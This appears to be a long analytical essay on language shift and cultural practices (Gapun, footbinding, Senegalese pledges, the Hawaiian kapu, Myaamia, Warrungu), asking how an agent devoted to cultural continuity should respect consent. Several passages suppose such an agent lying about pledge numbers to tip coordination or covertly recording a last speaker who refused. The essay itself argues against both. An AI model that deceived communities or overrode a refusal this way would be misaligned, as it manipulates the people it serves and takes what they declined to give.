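Don Kulick's fieldwork in Gapun, a village in Papua New Guinea where people are giving up Tayap for Tok Pisin, shows how a community can change languages without deciding to. In his Literary Hub essay *Why Does a Language Die*, he writes that he came to think "how" was a better question than "why", because he needed to find out what leads parents to stop teaching their language. He also asks whether a language can die without anybody really wanting it to.

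When Kulick first arrived in the village of Gapun in the 1980s, about 90 of its 130 people spoke Tayap. Thirty years later the number of speakers had halved, although the village had grown. People had come to associate Tok Pisin, the common language of the plantations where the men worked, with the goods and knowledge of the modern world. Parents drifted into using Tok Pisin with their children, and then criticized the children for not speaking Tayap. *Language Shift and Cultural Reproduction* (Kulick, 1992) describes people who were strongly attached to Tayap as part of their identity and a tie to their land, but who were abandoning it through a process they neither understood nor controlled.

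The children Kulick knew in the mid-1980s learned some Tayap. According to a passage from his 2019 book quoted in Far Outliers' *Stages of Language Attrition* (2021), a few of them became good at it but never used it. He predicts that if they do start speaking it when they are older, it will mostly be to scold younger people for not knowing it, and by then it will be too late. A survey of ability would count these young people as speakers, and they have already made most of the effort of learning, but they lack an occasion to use the language, or perhaps the wish to.

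It is harder to say whether the people of Gapun would rather have kept Tayap. Dobrin and Kulick, in *They don't see a problem*, report that many people in Papua New Guinea know their languages are giving way to Tok Pisin and are indifferent to it. Some older speakers lament the decline, but few people of any age seem ready to revive their languages. Dobrin and Kulick contrast this with the serious concern of Indigenous communities in Australia, New Zealand and Hawai'i.

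If the people of Gapun are indifferent about Tayap, their situation isn't like the village game, because they wouldn't gain much even if everyone taught the language. But people in the village game might look indifferent too. A parent who thinks she can't make a difference alone has little reason to plan a revival, and after some years she may stop thinking about it. Kulick's fieldwork is good evidence that a language can lapse without a decision, but much weaker evidence of what the villagers would have decided together.

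### Held in a practice nobody wants

Coordination can also trap people in a practice they would rather end. Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, applied this idea to footbinding in China and to female genital cutting in Africa, including infibulation, in which the cutter also closes most of the girl's wound. Unlike speaking a language, both practices cause severe injuries. Mackie compares how expectations keep each practice going.

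Footbinding began when a girl was about six to eight. Her family bent her four smaller toes under, forced the sole toward the heel and kept the foot tightly bandaged day and night. Perhaps one girl in ten died from it. Mackie argues that families went on doing this because they expected that no suitable man would marry a woman with natural feet. Even parents who hated the custom had reason to follow it, since a family that stopped alone would hurt its daughter's chances of marrying. The custom lasted about a thousand years, and the Manchu emperors' bans of 1665 and 1847 failed to end it. Yet in Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, the rate of binding fell from 99 percent in 1889 to 94 percent in 1899 and to zero by 1919.

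Mackie gives a pledge much of the credit for ending footbinding. Missionaries founded the first society against the practice in 1874 and borrowed the idea of a pledge from Americans who had promised to give up alcohol. Members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The promise about sons was essential because it gave daughters with unbound feet someone to marry. A Chinese society founded in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members. The campaigners also taught people that binding was harmful and that the rest of the world did without it.

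How this could work depends on two numbers, *k* and *t*. *k* is the size of the smallest group of families that would be better off with natural feet despite having fewer possible marriage partners. *t*, the tipping point, is the number of families that must change before every remaining family gains by following them. Education lowers both numbers by making footbinding seem worse and natural feet seem better. Once *t* falls below the number of families that have already pledged, the rest of the marriage market follows. In the village game, *k* and *t* are both 30 because not teaching has a payoff of 0 whatever anyone else does.

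By the same argument, persuasion can look useless for years. Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right on a single morning in 1967, and no driver could sensibly have switched first. Mackie mentions a religious party in Pakistan that told the pious to drive on the right and withdrew the order after two weeks of accidents. He advises reformers to measure attitudes rather than behavior, because behavior may not change until almost everyone is ready. An agent that measured its success by hours of speech could wrongly give up on families who were only waiting for one another.

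Mackie's clearest sign of a trap came from a 1980 survey of 110 Somali university students. About 60 percent of the women and 58 percent of the men thought genital cutting should end, but 66 percent of the women and 50 percent of the men planned to have it done to their daughters. The survey was small and students aren't typical, but Mackie's theory predicts this combination of opposing the practice and planning to continue it.

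Footbinding may have declined largely for economic reasons. In a note, Mackie reports that the anthropologist Hill Gates interviewed women in China who almost never recalled hearing any propaganda against binding. Gates thought the custom declined because factories undercut the textiles that girls with bound feet could make at home. Mackie replies that the anti-footbinding societies could have influenced the countryside indirectly. If Gates is right, though, the pledges mattered mostly for city families and elites, and a change in work ended the custom elsewhere. Her account is close to Mufwene's view that people give up a language when speaking it no longer benefits them economically.

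### What happened after the pledges

Mackie proposed that pledges might end genital cutting too. In 1998 he learned that villages in Senegal had already tried this without knowing of his article. He writes that the pledge succeeded "unequivocally" in the village of Malicounda, and that nearby villages discussed it and then made their own pledges. Many of these villages had taken part in education programs run by Tostan, an organization founded in Senegal in 1991. A typical program ended with a public declaration that the village would abandon cutting. With such a declaration, the people who keep the practice decide to abandon it themselves, rather than being ordered to by a ruler.

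Later evaluations were more cautious than Mackie. Diop, Moreau and Benga (2008), in *Evaluation of the long-term impact of the TOSTAN programme*, found that many people ended the practice after a declaration, but that nobody followed up and families who had stopped received too little support. The Population Council's *Senegal* (2008) concluded that the program and its declaration strongly influenced people to start abandoning the practice, but that extreme poverty limited what they could do with what they had learned.

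UNICEF's *Évaluation à long terme du programme de Tostan au Sénégal* (2008) shows how hard it is to isolate the effect. It surveyed about 900 women in 53 villages. Some villages had taken the program and made a declaration, some had only joined a declaration, and the comparison villages had in principle done neither. Among girls in the program villages, marriages before age 15 fell from 23 percent to 12 percent over roughly a decade, but they also fell in the comparison villages, from 18 percent to 13 percent. Forty percent of the women in the comparison villages had heard of Tostan, so those villages weren't a clean comparison. The survey found no effect on the health of mothers and children.

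In *What interventions are effective to prevent or respond to female genital mutilation?*, Matanda, Van Eekert and colleagues (2023) reviewed research from 2008 to 2020. They found only four studies of public declarations good enough to include and rated the approach "promising", a grade below "successful". Declarations seemed highly effective when someone continued to support the community afterwards. But most of the research they reviewed, on all kinds of programs, measured knowledge and attitudes, and few studies could establish what caused a change. Mackie would expect attitudes to change first, so the results are consistent with his theory, but they would also fit programs that change little except what people say. In *Shifting social norms, behavioural intentions and opposition to female genital mutilation*, published in September 2026, Matanda, Mchenga and colleagues still described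 the quantitative evidence on community programs as limited.

Some pledges also carry penalties as well as changing expectations. According to *Geographic Variation of Female Genital Mutilation and Legal Enforcement in Sub-Saharan Africa*, village chiefs in Senegal can fine families who break a pledge to abandon cutting, and the education programs spread fear of legal trouble. These pressures are easy to defend when a practice injures children, but because of them we can't conclude from a drop in cutting alone that families were glad to be free of it.

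### Evidence against the trap

*Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*, a study in Sudan by Efferson, Vogt and colleagues, raises a deeper doubt about whether families cut because other families do. It first presents that theory as a game. Cutting lowers a family's payoff by *c* and a successful marriage raises it by *b*, but only families with the same practice can marry each other. Every family ends up cutting if the share that already does is above (*b* + *c*)/(2*b*), and none does if the share is below that. If *b* is 10 and *c* is 4, the tipping point is 70 percent, so where every family cuts, a program would need to persuade just over 30 percent of them to stop together. The theory therefore predicts that either almost everyone in a community cuts or almost no one does.

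Efferson and colleagues tested this in 45 communities in the state of Gezira in 2013. Because parents might not answer truthfully, the researchers used a custom of putting henna on a girl's feet when she is cut, which stays on her toenails for weeks. Photographers took pictures of the feet of girls starting school, and doctors asked the girls whether they had been "purified", the local word for cut. In 44 of the 45 communities, some girls had been cut and others had not, and there was no gap between a group of communities with low rates and a group with high rates. A separate test of about 2,260 adults measured how quickly they linked drawings of cut and uncut girls with good or bad words. Their attitudes formed one broad spread, whereas two competing norms should have produced two clusters.

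In every community the researchers studied, some families said they would refuse a marriage over cutting, so coordination matters to them. But families who cut often live next door to families who don't, so the idea that a whole community is stuck in one practice can't be right for Gezira. In the University of Zurich's account of the study, Vogt warns that a declaration may attract only families already inclined to stop, while the rest have private reasons that a neighbor's pledge doesn't change.

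The same could be true of a language. Families' choices about teaching it must depend on each other to some extent, because a language needs other speakers, but families might differ much more in how they value the language than in what they expect of their neighbors. In that case, a pledge to teach it would attract the families who valued it most and wouldn't change what the others did. An agent therefore couldn't assume from a language's decline alone that the cause was a coordination problem or pressure.

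### What this means for consent

Suppose each of a village's 50 families stops teaching its children the local language, for good reasons of its own. Together these choices end the language, but no family decided that it should end, and neither did the village as a whole. Each family decided only about its own children, and no one asked the families to compare a village with the language to a village without it.

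This matters most for an agent whose goal is to let the bearers' free decision take effect. If the villagers have never faced the question of whether to let their language go, they have made no decision for the agent to respect or override, and it has a reason to help them make one. The earlier suggestion that such an agent should do nothing in the village assumed that they had already decided. Not every change needs a meeting, though. If the parents said that they didn't want to teach the language and also didn't care whether the other children spoke it, the agent would have nothing to coordinate.

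Where the families do care, the agent could use a pledge to find out whether they would act together. It could ask each family privately whether it would teach the language if at least 34 others did the same. If 35 families agreed, the agent would tell them and they could begin in the same season, when teaching would be worth 1 to each of them, and more as others joined. If too few agreed, every promise would lapse and the agent wouldn't name any family. Privacy is important in a village of 400, where a family that refused publicly might lose its neighbors' goodwill. The pledge wouldn't need much enforcement afterwards, because neighbors can hear which language parents use with their children, whereas cutting is harder to observe.

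A compulsory school could bring about the same result as the pledge, with every child speaking the language and every family 4 better off. But if the agent has misjudged the families and teaching really takes 12 in effort, hardly anyone will sign the pledge and the families will lose nothing, whereas the school would go ahead and leave each of them 2 worse off. Helping people to coordinate isn't the same as overriding them, because a pledge changes what families can expect from one another and leaves each of them free to say no.

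An agent could still misuse it. Suppose only 20 families sign, and the agent announces that 40 have. If the others believe this, teaching seems worth 2, so they join in and the announcement becomes true. Each family might be pleased with the result, but they would have agreed because of a lie. An agent rewarded for continuity would have a strong incentive to tell that lie.

Footbinding shows the danger of making an agent's objective to keep practices in use. Such an agent would have counted Tinghsien in 1889, where 99 percent of girls had bound feet, as a great success. The village could have a milder version of this problem. Suppose every family privately finds the three-week harvest rite exhausting and attends only because staying away would insult the others. They might welcome help in ending it together. An agent that would organize a pledge to save the language, but not one to give up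 the rite, would be using coordination to keep practices going, whatever it told the villagers about their right to decide.

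## Who may decide: dissenters, leaders and descendants

Suppose only eight of the village's 50 families sign the pledge to teach the old language. That is too few, so every promise lapses, and the agent could report that the community has given up its language. But the eight families still want their children to speak it. If they value the language four times as much as the families in the earlier game did, each gains 40*p* − 6 from teaching it. With *p* at 0.16, that is a small gain of 0.4, even if nobody joins them. They ask the agent for lessons. Some of the other 42 families find this embarrassing and ask it to refuse.

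The 42 families have a right to stop. They can speak the national language at home and keep their children away from the lessons. Their authority covers only what their own households speak, so they have no right to make the other eight families stop. The agent can therefore teach the eight families' children, but those families can't insist that anyone else's children attend.

If each family decides for itself, the agent also rarely has to settle who belongs to the community. Perhaps 150 people have moved from the village to town, and a vote that included them would turn out differently. Sallabank notes that speakers help set the boundaries of their language. The boundaries of a community are probably no more fixed.

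Some practices need more people than still want to take part. If a harvest rite takes 40 dancers and only 15 villagers want to continue, the rite ends for those 15 too. The 15 lose something they cared about, but the others have only withdrawn their own labor, which they were entitled to do. It would be different if the others locked the dancing ground or fined anyone who tried a version of the rite for 15 dancers.

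The distinction is hardest to apply when a practice binds people who don't want it, because they can stop only if others lose the power to enforce it.

### The end of the kapu system

The kapu system was a set of sacred prohibitions that governed life in Hawaii for centuries. Men and women could not eat together, and women could not eat pork, bananas or coconuts. Many violations carried the death penalty, according to *Kekuaokalani and the Kapu* (Young, 2023). By custom, the rules lapsed while people mourned a ruling chief, and the new ruler then restored them. After King Kamehameha died on May 8, 1819, his son Liholiho, who was about 21, never restored them.

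Kaʻahumanu, the late king's favorite wife, had claimed a share in the government and wanted to be rid of the kapu. Punahou Bulletin's *Ending the Kapu* reports that she told the new king that some people might wish to obey the kapu, but that she and her people intended to be free. In the version on the history site Images of Old Hawaiʻi, she promised those who kept the old laws that "we will not molest you". Punahou Bulletin takes her speech from an 1884 account, so the wording may not be exact.

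In November, at a feast with separate tables for men and women, Liholiho sat down with the women and ate. He then ordered temples and images destroyed throughout the islands. The high priest, Hewahewa, agreed and by some accounts set the first fire.

A handful of people made the decision. *Pu'ukohola Heiau, Kaloko-Honokohau, Pu'uhonua O Honaunau*, a history of three Hawaiian sites by Rhodes and Greene, names Kaʻahumanu, the king's mother Keōpūolani, the chief minister Kalanimoku and the high priest. The nineteenth-century historian Samuel Kamakau adds a third royal woman, Hoapiliwahine, in *Moʻolelo of Elizabeta Kaʻahumanu*. Rhodes and Greene find no strong demand for the change among ordinary people. But commoners had grown more skeptical, partly because of heavy taxes and partly because they saw foreigners break the kapu without coming to harm.

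Others wanted to keep the old religion. John Papa ʻĪʻī, an attendant of the king, later recalled weeping in front of him and begging him to stop. *Kalanimoku* (Del Piano, 2009) describes how many chiefs prepared to fight. Their leader was the king's cousin Kekuaokalani, who had inherited the care of the war god from Kamehameha. He demanded that the king withdraw his edicts against the priesthood, let people rebuild the temples, and dismiss Kaʻahumanu and Kalanimoku.

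Talks failed, and the two sides fought at Kuamoʻo on about December 20. Young (2025), in *Battle of Kuamo‘o*, puts the royal army at nearly 1,500, some with firearms, against a smaller and worse-armed force. Kekuaokalani and his wife Manono, who fought beside him, both died there. By one estimate the battle killed hundreds of people. The king pardoned the surviving rebels, and his government put down a second revolt at Hāmākua.

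### Was it self-determination?

While Kamehameha lived, his officials executed people they caught breaking the kapu, so Kaʻahumanu couldn't safely stop observing it until somebody abolished the penalty. Abolishing it took away believers' power to make her comply, but a right to keep up a practice doesn't include a right to force it on others. If the king had only abolished the penalty, believers could still have eaten apart and worshipped in the temples.

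The order to destroy the temples forced other people to give up their practices. Kaʻahumanu could have eaten pork with her husband's son without it, and it contradicted the promise in her own speech. A fisherman who had never wanted anyone punished lost his temple, just as the chiefs who had wanted punishment did. Kekuaokalani's demands were also mixed. He had a good claim to rebuild temples for those who wanted them, but a much weaker one to restore the priests' authority over everyone else.

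The king might well have lost his throne if he had tolerated the old religion. In 1782 an earlier king had left the government to his son and the war god to his nephew Kamehameha, who defeated the son in battle within the year. Liholiho now had the government, and his cousin had the same god. Rhodes and Greene cite several scholars who explain the abolition by this kind of politics. William Davenport points out that priests could weaken a ruler by reading the omens against him, and that supporting them took labor and produce the chiefs wanted for foreign trade. Stephenie Levin argues that the rulers meant to strengthen the central government, and that the people had not already rejected the beliefs.

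These explanations make the order to destroy the temples easier to understand. They also suggest that the rulers were not deciding on behalf of worshippers whether the religion was worth keeping. A king could have refused to contribute by cutting off the priests' supplies, and left the temples standing. Kekuaokalani might still have gone to war.

If self-determination means freedom from foreign rule, Hawaii in 1819 is a strong case. No foreign power ordered the abolition of the kapu system, and the first company of Protestant missionaries didn't arrive until April 1820. Davenport calls the abolition a deliberate act by the islands' legitimate government. Malcolm Webb doubts it would have happened without foreign contact, but people can learn from foreigners and still decide for themselves.

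If consent means that the bearers of a practice decide what becomes of it, the case is much weaker. Many Hawaiians hid their images and kept worshipping. A few years later, searchers found more than a hundred images in caves at one place and burned them, and a missionary journal reported in 1826 that multitudes still worshipped in secret. Missionaries weren't neutral, but they had little reason to exaggerate how many people were ignoring them. Families also kept their household gods. Davenport thinks these had always mattered more to most Hawaiians, because worshipping the major gods was largely a privilege of the chiefs.

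An agent that asked "the community" for consent in 1819 would in practice have asked the king, and would have helped him burn temples. If it had asked Kekuaokalani, it might have helped him restore the priests' power. It would have done better to ask whom each decision bound. The king could decide the government's penalties, taxes and rituals, but he had no comparable authority over what a family did with an image in its own house.

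The elders of the invented village are in a similar position. If they run the harvest rite, they may hold it one last time and then give up their roles. The agent should accept this and stop urging them to continue. But if a few families want to hold their own rite the next year, the agent should not use the elders' decision as a reason to turn them away.

This agrees with one way of thinking about heritage law. Blake (2020), in *Participation in Safeguarding Intangible Cultural Heritage Viewed as a Human Rights Imperative*, sees a paradox in that law, because international standards imply interests that everyone shares, while heritage differs between cultures. She places UNESCO's 2003 convention on living heritage within a framework of human rights. If taking part in heritage is a human right, it seems to follow that each member holds it, including those who lose the vote. The right would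 then equally protect an elder who wants to go on and a daughter who wants to leave, but it wouldn't settle practical questions such as how they should share a dancing ground.

### People who are not yet born

Nobody can ask the villagers' great-grandchildren for consent, and some of them may want the language back. The argument on their behalf is that once the last speakers die, descendants who could not object have to live with a choice they can't undo.

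In a 1980 essay, the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an "open future", meaning that adults shouldn't close off choices that a child could one day make for herself. But parents couldn't respect a right to every possible future, because every upbringing closes some off. A child raised in a village can't also grow up in a city, and a child whose parents can't afford a violin won't spend her childhood playing one. We don't usually say that these children have been wronged.

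That reply works well for an ordinary family, where a girl who never learned the violin can still find a teacher at 30. It works less well for the last speakers of a language, because if they don't pass it on, they close the option for their own children and everyone after them. At most, this gives them a stronger reason to continue than other people have. Their descendants will have another language, and much else that the village never had, so it is hard to argue that they will lack anything they need to live well.

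The non-identity problem also complicates descendants' complaints. Suppose a woman's parents met in town, where both had gone because they spoke the national language so well. If the village had kept to the old language, they would never have met and she would not exist. She can regret that nobody taught her the old language, but she can't say that the shift left her worse off than she would otherwise have been. The problem doesn't affect children who are already alive when their parents switch, who have the clearest claim.

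An agent can't easily predict what descendants will want either, because, as Appiah saw, teaching shapes what people want. Children who learned the language would probably be glad of it, and many who didn't would not miss it, just as Davis doesn't miss Yiddish. In Hawaii, a visitor in 1834 and 1835 reported that young people already looked on a ruined temple much as the British looked on the remains of the druids. They had grown up with missionary schools and without working temples, so their detachment was largely a result of the change and isn't evidence of whether the change was right. An agent that preferred continuity could always predict that descendants would be grateful, and could make that prediction come true by teaching the children.

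The number of descendants makes this worse. The village has 400 people now but may have thousands of descendants, so an agent that added up everyone's interests could use the descendants' interests to override the parents on any question. The Quebec laws that Taylor defends at least had the support of a living majority, whereas in the village only the agent would be speaking for the descendants.

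### The return of Myaamia

Descendants sometimes want a language back, and with good enough records they can recover part of it. According to Miami University's *Sharing their Myaamia culture*, the Miami people's language, Myaamia, declined after they were forced out of Ohio in 1846, first to Kansas and then to Oklahoma, and after mandatory boarding schools. By the late twentieth century nobody used it.

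The Endangered Languages Project's *myaamiaki eemamwiciki 'the Myaamia people awaken'* dates the Myaamia language revival to 1991. Ten years later, the Miami Tribe of Oklahoma and Miami University in Ohio formed a partnership that became the Myaamia Center. Its linguists use archival records to build a dictionary that anyone in the community can use online. According to Aacimotaatiiyankwi's *How we revitalize the Myaamia language* (2025), the center's database had more than 100,000 words and phrases as of October 2024, after over 30 years of work.

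It is harder to say how many people speak the language. In The World's *How the Miami Tribe got its language back* (2016), Daryl Baldwin, who led the work, estimated that 500 people used Myaamia regularly, "even if it is just a word or two", so his figure is not a count of fluent speakers. *Miami Tribe of Oklahoma awarded national honor for revitalization effort* (Kissell, 2023) describes the first generation in 100 years to learn to speak it. More recent figures cover the institution rather than the speakers. According to Miami University (2026), the center has grown from one employee to 26, and the university's program for Myaamia students will reach 145 graduates this year.

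The revival has also become a model, and WYSU's *Myaamia Center grant will double efforts to revive Indigenous languages nationwide* (2025) reports that a 2025 grant allowed the center to extend its work with other communities, mostly ones whose languages are dormant or nearly so. Cataloguers have begun to record such changes too. Sallabank notes that one edition of Ethnologue moved two languages from "extinct" to "dormant".

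Myaamia shows that a language without speakers can be revived, but it is weaker evidence for a duty to keep speaking one. The Miami people lost their language through removal and compulsory schooling, so today's learners are recovering something that others took from their ancestors, and they can reasonably expect the United States to help pay for it. If the village's parents freely let their language go, their great-grandchildren would have no such claim against an outsider, and any complaint would be against their own family. Revivals also attract more attention than indifference, so we hear from the descendants who want a language back and seldom from those who never think about it.

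### What records can replace

If descendants can learn from records, the argument from irreversibility gets weaker as the records get better. Suppose there is a probability of 0.4 that a child in the village will want the language once she is grown, in which case it will be worth 20 to her, and otherwise nothing. Teaching her now takes 6 in effort, so it is worth

0.4 × 20 − 6 = 2.

If the language lapses without any record, the option is worth 0. If a good archive lets her learn it as an adult for an effort of 12, the option is worth

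0.4 × (20 − 12) = 3.2.

The good archive is better because only the people who want the language have to learn it. With a poor archive that raises the effort to 17, the option is worth only 1.2, and teaching her now is better. Teaching her now also beats the good archive if the language is worth only 15 to her because she has hardly anyone to speak it with, since the good archive is then worth 1.2 as well. The parents do much of the work of teaching while the grown child gets the benefit, so even a large positive total wouldn't entitle her to their work.

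Linguists usually aim to leave recordings, a grammar, a vocabulary and a collection of texts. A learner can use these to find out how words sounded and how speakers built sentences. She can't learn from them how to comfort a baby or tease a cousin unless somebody thought to record it. A living speaker can answer new questions and tell her when her joke isn't funny. The learner also can't recover anything that was lost before the recording began. Warrungu, an Aboriginal language of northeast Australia, had already lost its avoidance style, a special way of speaking used around certain relatives.

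Warrungu nevertheless shows how a record can make it possible to teach a language after its last fluent speaker has died. That speaker, Alf Palmer, was born around 1880 and died in 1981. In the early 1970s he worked with a young Japanese linguist, Tasaku Tsunoda, and used to say that the language would die with him. Tsunoda (2016), in *Language Endangerment and Language Revitalization*, recalls Palmer telling him, "I'll teach you everything I know, so put it down properly". In March 2002 Tsunoda began teaching Warrungu to Warrungu people. A photograph from that month includes Palmer's granddaughter Rachel Cummins and two of his great-granddaughters.

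Palmer's reasoning was close to the argument from irreversibility. He couldn't keep the language in use by himself, so he left others the means to take it up. An agent in the village could offer the grandparents the same chance without requiring the parents to change how they speak to their children.

### When the bearers refuse to be recorded

Some people don't want what Palmer wanted. The Pueblo of Jemez in New Mexico forbids anyone to write down its language, Towa, partly to keep outsiders from exploiting it. People there still speak Towa, and they want it to pass from person to person rather than through books. An agent that took willingness to record a language as a sign of commitment to it would wrongly conclude that they don't care about Towa.

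Other people allow records but limit their use. Tsunoda asks his readers to respect the custom among Aboriginal Australians of not mentioning the names of people who have died, especially recently. He also asked the families of deceased speakers for permission to quote them. Rachel Cummins gave permission for her grandfather, and Tsunoda lists several people for whom he could not obtain it. This practice gives descendants a say over existing records, a more modest role than having their future wishes used to justify making new ones.

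A community may also disagree about recording. Suppose a grandmother in the village wants to leave her stories to her great-grandchildren and the elders object. If she tells these stories to anyone who visits, she has the right to record them, and the elders' objection has no more force than the 42 families' objection to lessons. But her right to continue the harvest rite doesn't include a right to publish its secret words. Everyone who knows the words, including her, learned them on the understanding that they would keep them secret, and she can't release the others from that agreement by herself.

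The hardest case is a last speaker who refuses to be recorded. There is some case for recording her anyway. A hidden microphone wouldn't force her to speak the language or stop her from speaking another, the agent could seal the recordings for 50 years, and without them the loss to her descendants would be permanent. We also sometimes approve of people who ignored such wishes. Franz Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to burn his unpublished manuscripts, but Brod published them after Kafka's death in 1924, and few readers regret that he did.

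But Brod saved papers that already existed, and their author was dead. To record a living woman against her will, the agent would have to deceive her every day and take something she had decided not to give. Others in the village would suffer too if they found out, because they would learn that refusing the agent only made it hide its microphones. They might reasonably stop using the old language wherever it could hear them.

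The appeal to descendants also supports recording less than it first appears to. Descendants have a special claim on the language because it was their ancestors', and those ancestors can pass on conditions along with it. Some great-grandchildren would be grateful to hear the secret recordings, but others would see their great-grandmother's refusal as part of what she left them and would be ashamed to listen. The agent cannot know which group will be larger, and it has an incentive to guess in favor of recording if its objective rewards continuity.

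So a possible benefit to descendants can't justify recording someone who has refused. It does give the agent a good reason to make the offer while she is alive, to tell her about Palmer's great-granddaughters, and to propose terms that might meet her objection, such as a recording that only her family may open. If she still says no, the agent should leave the offer open and not keep repeating it, even though her refusal, unlike the parents' choice of which language to speak at dinner, becomes final when she dies.

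Descendants have a stronger claim on recordings that people made willingly. If the grandmother recorded her stories before she died and new leaders later wanted the tapes destroyed, the agent could keep the tapes but close the archive to outsiders. That would meet most of the leaders' concerns about exploitation, and her great-grandchildren could still decide whether to listen.

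## The value of continuity apart from the bearers' wishes

Suppose the invented village has met every condition so far. Nobody mocks the old language, every parent knows that a baby can learn two languages, the pledge revealed no hidden majority for teaching the old one, and the grandparents have recorded all they wished to. The families still give up the language. An agent built only to protect their free decision would have no reason to object. A designer who wanted the agent to do more would need a reason to keep a language in use that doesn't depend on its speakers wanting it.

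The Ubykh, a people from the Black Sea coast of the Caucasus, decided to stop speaking their language. Ostler (2011), in *Why Should We Protect Endangered Languages?*, describes how Russia finally defeated and expelled them in the nineteenth century. They settled near Istanbul and deliberately chose to fit in with their Turkish-speaking neighbors, though a few families held out at first. Tevfik Esenç, the last speaker, was brought up largely by his grandparents and learned the language a generation after most people had lost it. He described the old customs and sagas to the French linguist Georges Dumézil, and died in 1992. Refugees don't choose under good conditions, but the decision was the community's own, and a rich record survives.

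Ostler, who chairs the Foundation for Endangered Languages, still counts this as a loss. He says a language is "valued by its speakers, and hence valuable". That explains why Esenç's death was sad, but it gives no reason to regret a language's disappearance when every speaker is content with it. Ostler adds that people can join a larger society and keep their own language too, so only administrators clearly gain when a language disappears. He overlooks parents, who are spared the effort of raising children in two languages.

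### Science and local knowledge

Linguists find out what human language can be like by studying languages unlike their own. In some, the grammar of every statement shows whether the speaker saw the thing, heard about it or worked it out. Davis suspects that if only one language existed, scholars would have many theories about why no other kind was possible. Davis also quotes a 1766 letter in which Samuel Johnson wrote that languages often supply the only evidence of ancient migrations.

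As Davis argues, this curiosity supports a thorough record more than living use. *Why should we care about languages that are dying?* (2014), a post on the blog Humans Who Read Grammars, makes the same point. In *The Urgency of Language Documentation* (2017), McPherson also favors recording, but because she thinks it naive to hope to stop most of the losses without an unlikely change in political and economic conditions.

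Scientists have some interest in a language staying in use. A linguist can't use a recording to study how children learn a difficult verb or how the grammar changes over the next fifty years. But researchers have the same interest in any volunteer who might leave a study, and nobody thinks a volunteer must stay for life because the data would be better. Scientific interest also gives an agent odd priorities because, as Davis notes, it favors languages with unusual features over languages whose communities care about them. An agent that followed it might turn away a community that wanted help with an ordinary language and keep pressing the village about its rare verbs.

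Local knowledge can matter to people who will never hear of the community that holds it. Davis quotes the writer Judith Thurman on the Haunóo, farmers on the Philippine island of Mindoro who have forty expressions for types of soil. Thurman also recounts how drug researchers in the 1950s studied folk remedies for diabetes based on the rosy periwinkle and isolated a substance that doctors use to treat Hodgkin's disease. The healers who had led them to the plant received none of the profits.

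The folk remedy was for diabetes and the drug treats a cancer, so the healers' knowledge helped the researchers choose what to study but not foresee what they would find. A list of plants and their uses, in any language, could have helped them just as much. Davis thinks this reason applies only to some languages, since a dialect from a well-traveled part of Europe is unlikely to contain much natural history that scientists don't know. He also quotes Nikhil Krishnan's reminder that languages can preserve mistakes, such as counting whales as fish, and values that few activists want to keep, such as the caste distinctions marked by honorifics.

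A list of medicinal plants leaves out skills such as recognizing that a leaf is a week too old to use. That skill depends more on gathering plants than on speaking a certain language. It can outlast the community's language if a grandmother takes the children into the forest and teaches them in the national language. It can also disappear while the community's language thrives, if everyone buys medicine at the clinic. An agent that cared about the knowledge should pay more attention to whether children still go gathering than to which language they speak at home.

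If a villager knew of a plant that cured a disease killing people elsewhere, she might well have a duty to share it, on better terms than the periwinkle healers got. She could fulfil that duty by telling a doctor, and wouldn't also have to raise children who could name the plant in the old language.

### Distinctive ways of thinking

Some people believe that each language gives its speakers a view of the world that nobody could have without it, an idea usually named after the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf. If they are right, a record of a language would save very little, because reading its grammar wouldn't make anyone think in it. Davis illustrates the strong version of this idea by quoting Suzanne Romaine on the Hawaiian word *sulufura*, a partly Hawaiianized form of "sulphur". Hawaiian already had *kūkae pele*, "Pele's excrement", after the volcano goddess. Unlike the borrowed word, the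 older term belongs to a family of words that connect plants and minerals with gods. Davis wonders whether this is a different view of the world or a set of colorful myths that people could tell just as well in English.

Experiments support a much weaker version of this claim. Russian has separate words for light blue and dark blue. In one study, people had to say which of two blue squares matched a third. Russian speakers answered 124 milliseconds faster on average when the two squares fell on opposite sides of the Russian boundary, and English speakers showed no such effect. Davis accepts the result but thinks the effect is far too small to justify the labor of preserving a language. The linguist John McWhorter, quoted in The Forward's *McWhorter Questions Efforts To Save Dying Languages*, calls the belief that a world view dies with a language "fragile". He argues that new languages arise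 because groups live apart, and that this process has nothing to do with the details of their cultures.

Davis considers the question open, because nobody knows how to detect a world view except through the way people talk. If the strong version turned out to be true, it would be the best of these reasons for living use, but a poor basis for demanding it. Someone would have to bring up children to think in a certain way, against their parents' wishes, so that the world contained more kinds of thought. That treats the children as a means to diversity. The parents also speak both languages, so they can judge better than an outsider what their children would miss.

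### A language as a human achievement

Davis also considers the view that a language is one of the great creations of the human mind, and that we should preserve it as we preserve paintings and buildings. This reason applies even if no one finds the language useful. But keeping a language in use takes its speakers' labor, so it is more like a dance than a painting. A film can preserve the steps, and few people would say that the last dancers must keep dancing because the dance is beautiful.

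The film would be an imperfect copy, and so is a grammar. Davis explains that recording a language also makes it more regular, since the linguist has to decide whether an odd word is a mistake, a borrowing or one speaker's personal style. This is a reason to record more speakers for longer, but it doesn't show that only living use can preserve a language. Davis thinks that if songs and sagas survive translation well, translating them may preserve them better than keeping the language would, and would also let other people enjoy them.

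People's feelings about such achievements seem to depend on history. The philosopher Neil Levy, whom Davis cites, claims that nobody feels strongly about preserving invented languages, and concludes that we value languages only as products of a certain kind of past. Davis is less sure, because Esperanto is about 140 years old and has native speakers and a sizable literature. If Levy is right, part of what makes the village's language valuable is that many generations of villagers made it, which will still be true when nobody speaks it.

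### Cohen's defense of what exists

G. A. Cohen's *Rescuing conservatism* (2011) defends a bias toward keeping what is valuable, even when something of greater value could replace it. On this view, it is a mistake to value a language only for the knowledge or beauty it provides, because we should then be willing to exchange it for something that provides more.

Suppose an agent could design a new language for the village that was easier to learn than the old one and better for poetry. If only the amount of value mattered, the villagers should adopt it. Many people would feel that this reasoning misses something, and Cohen's distinctions help explain what it misses. We can value a thing as the particular valuable thing it is, so a better one isn't a substitute. We can also value something because of our own relation to it, as a grandmother values the language in which her mother sang to her.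 Cohen also discusses, more briefly, the idea that people must accept some things as given.

*Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (Sass 2021) shows that someone who wants to maximise value can explain many such cases too, by counting a thing's history as part of its worth. The designed language has no history, so it might be worth less after all. The two views still differ in some cases. If an agent had to choose between maintaining one living language and reviving two dormant ones with equally long histories, a maximiser would probably revive the two, while someone with Cohen's bias would favour the living one.

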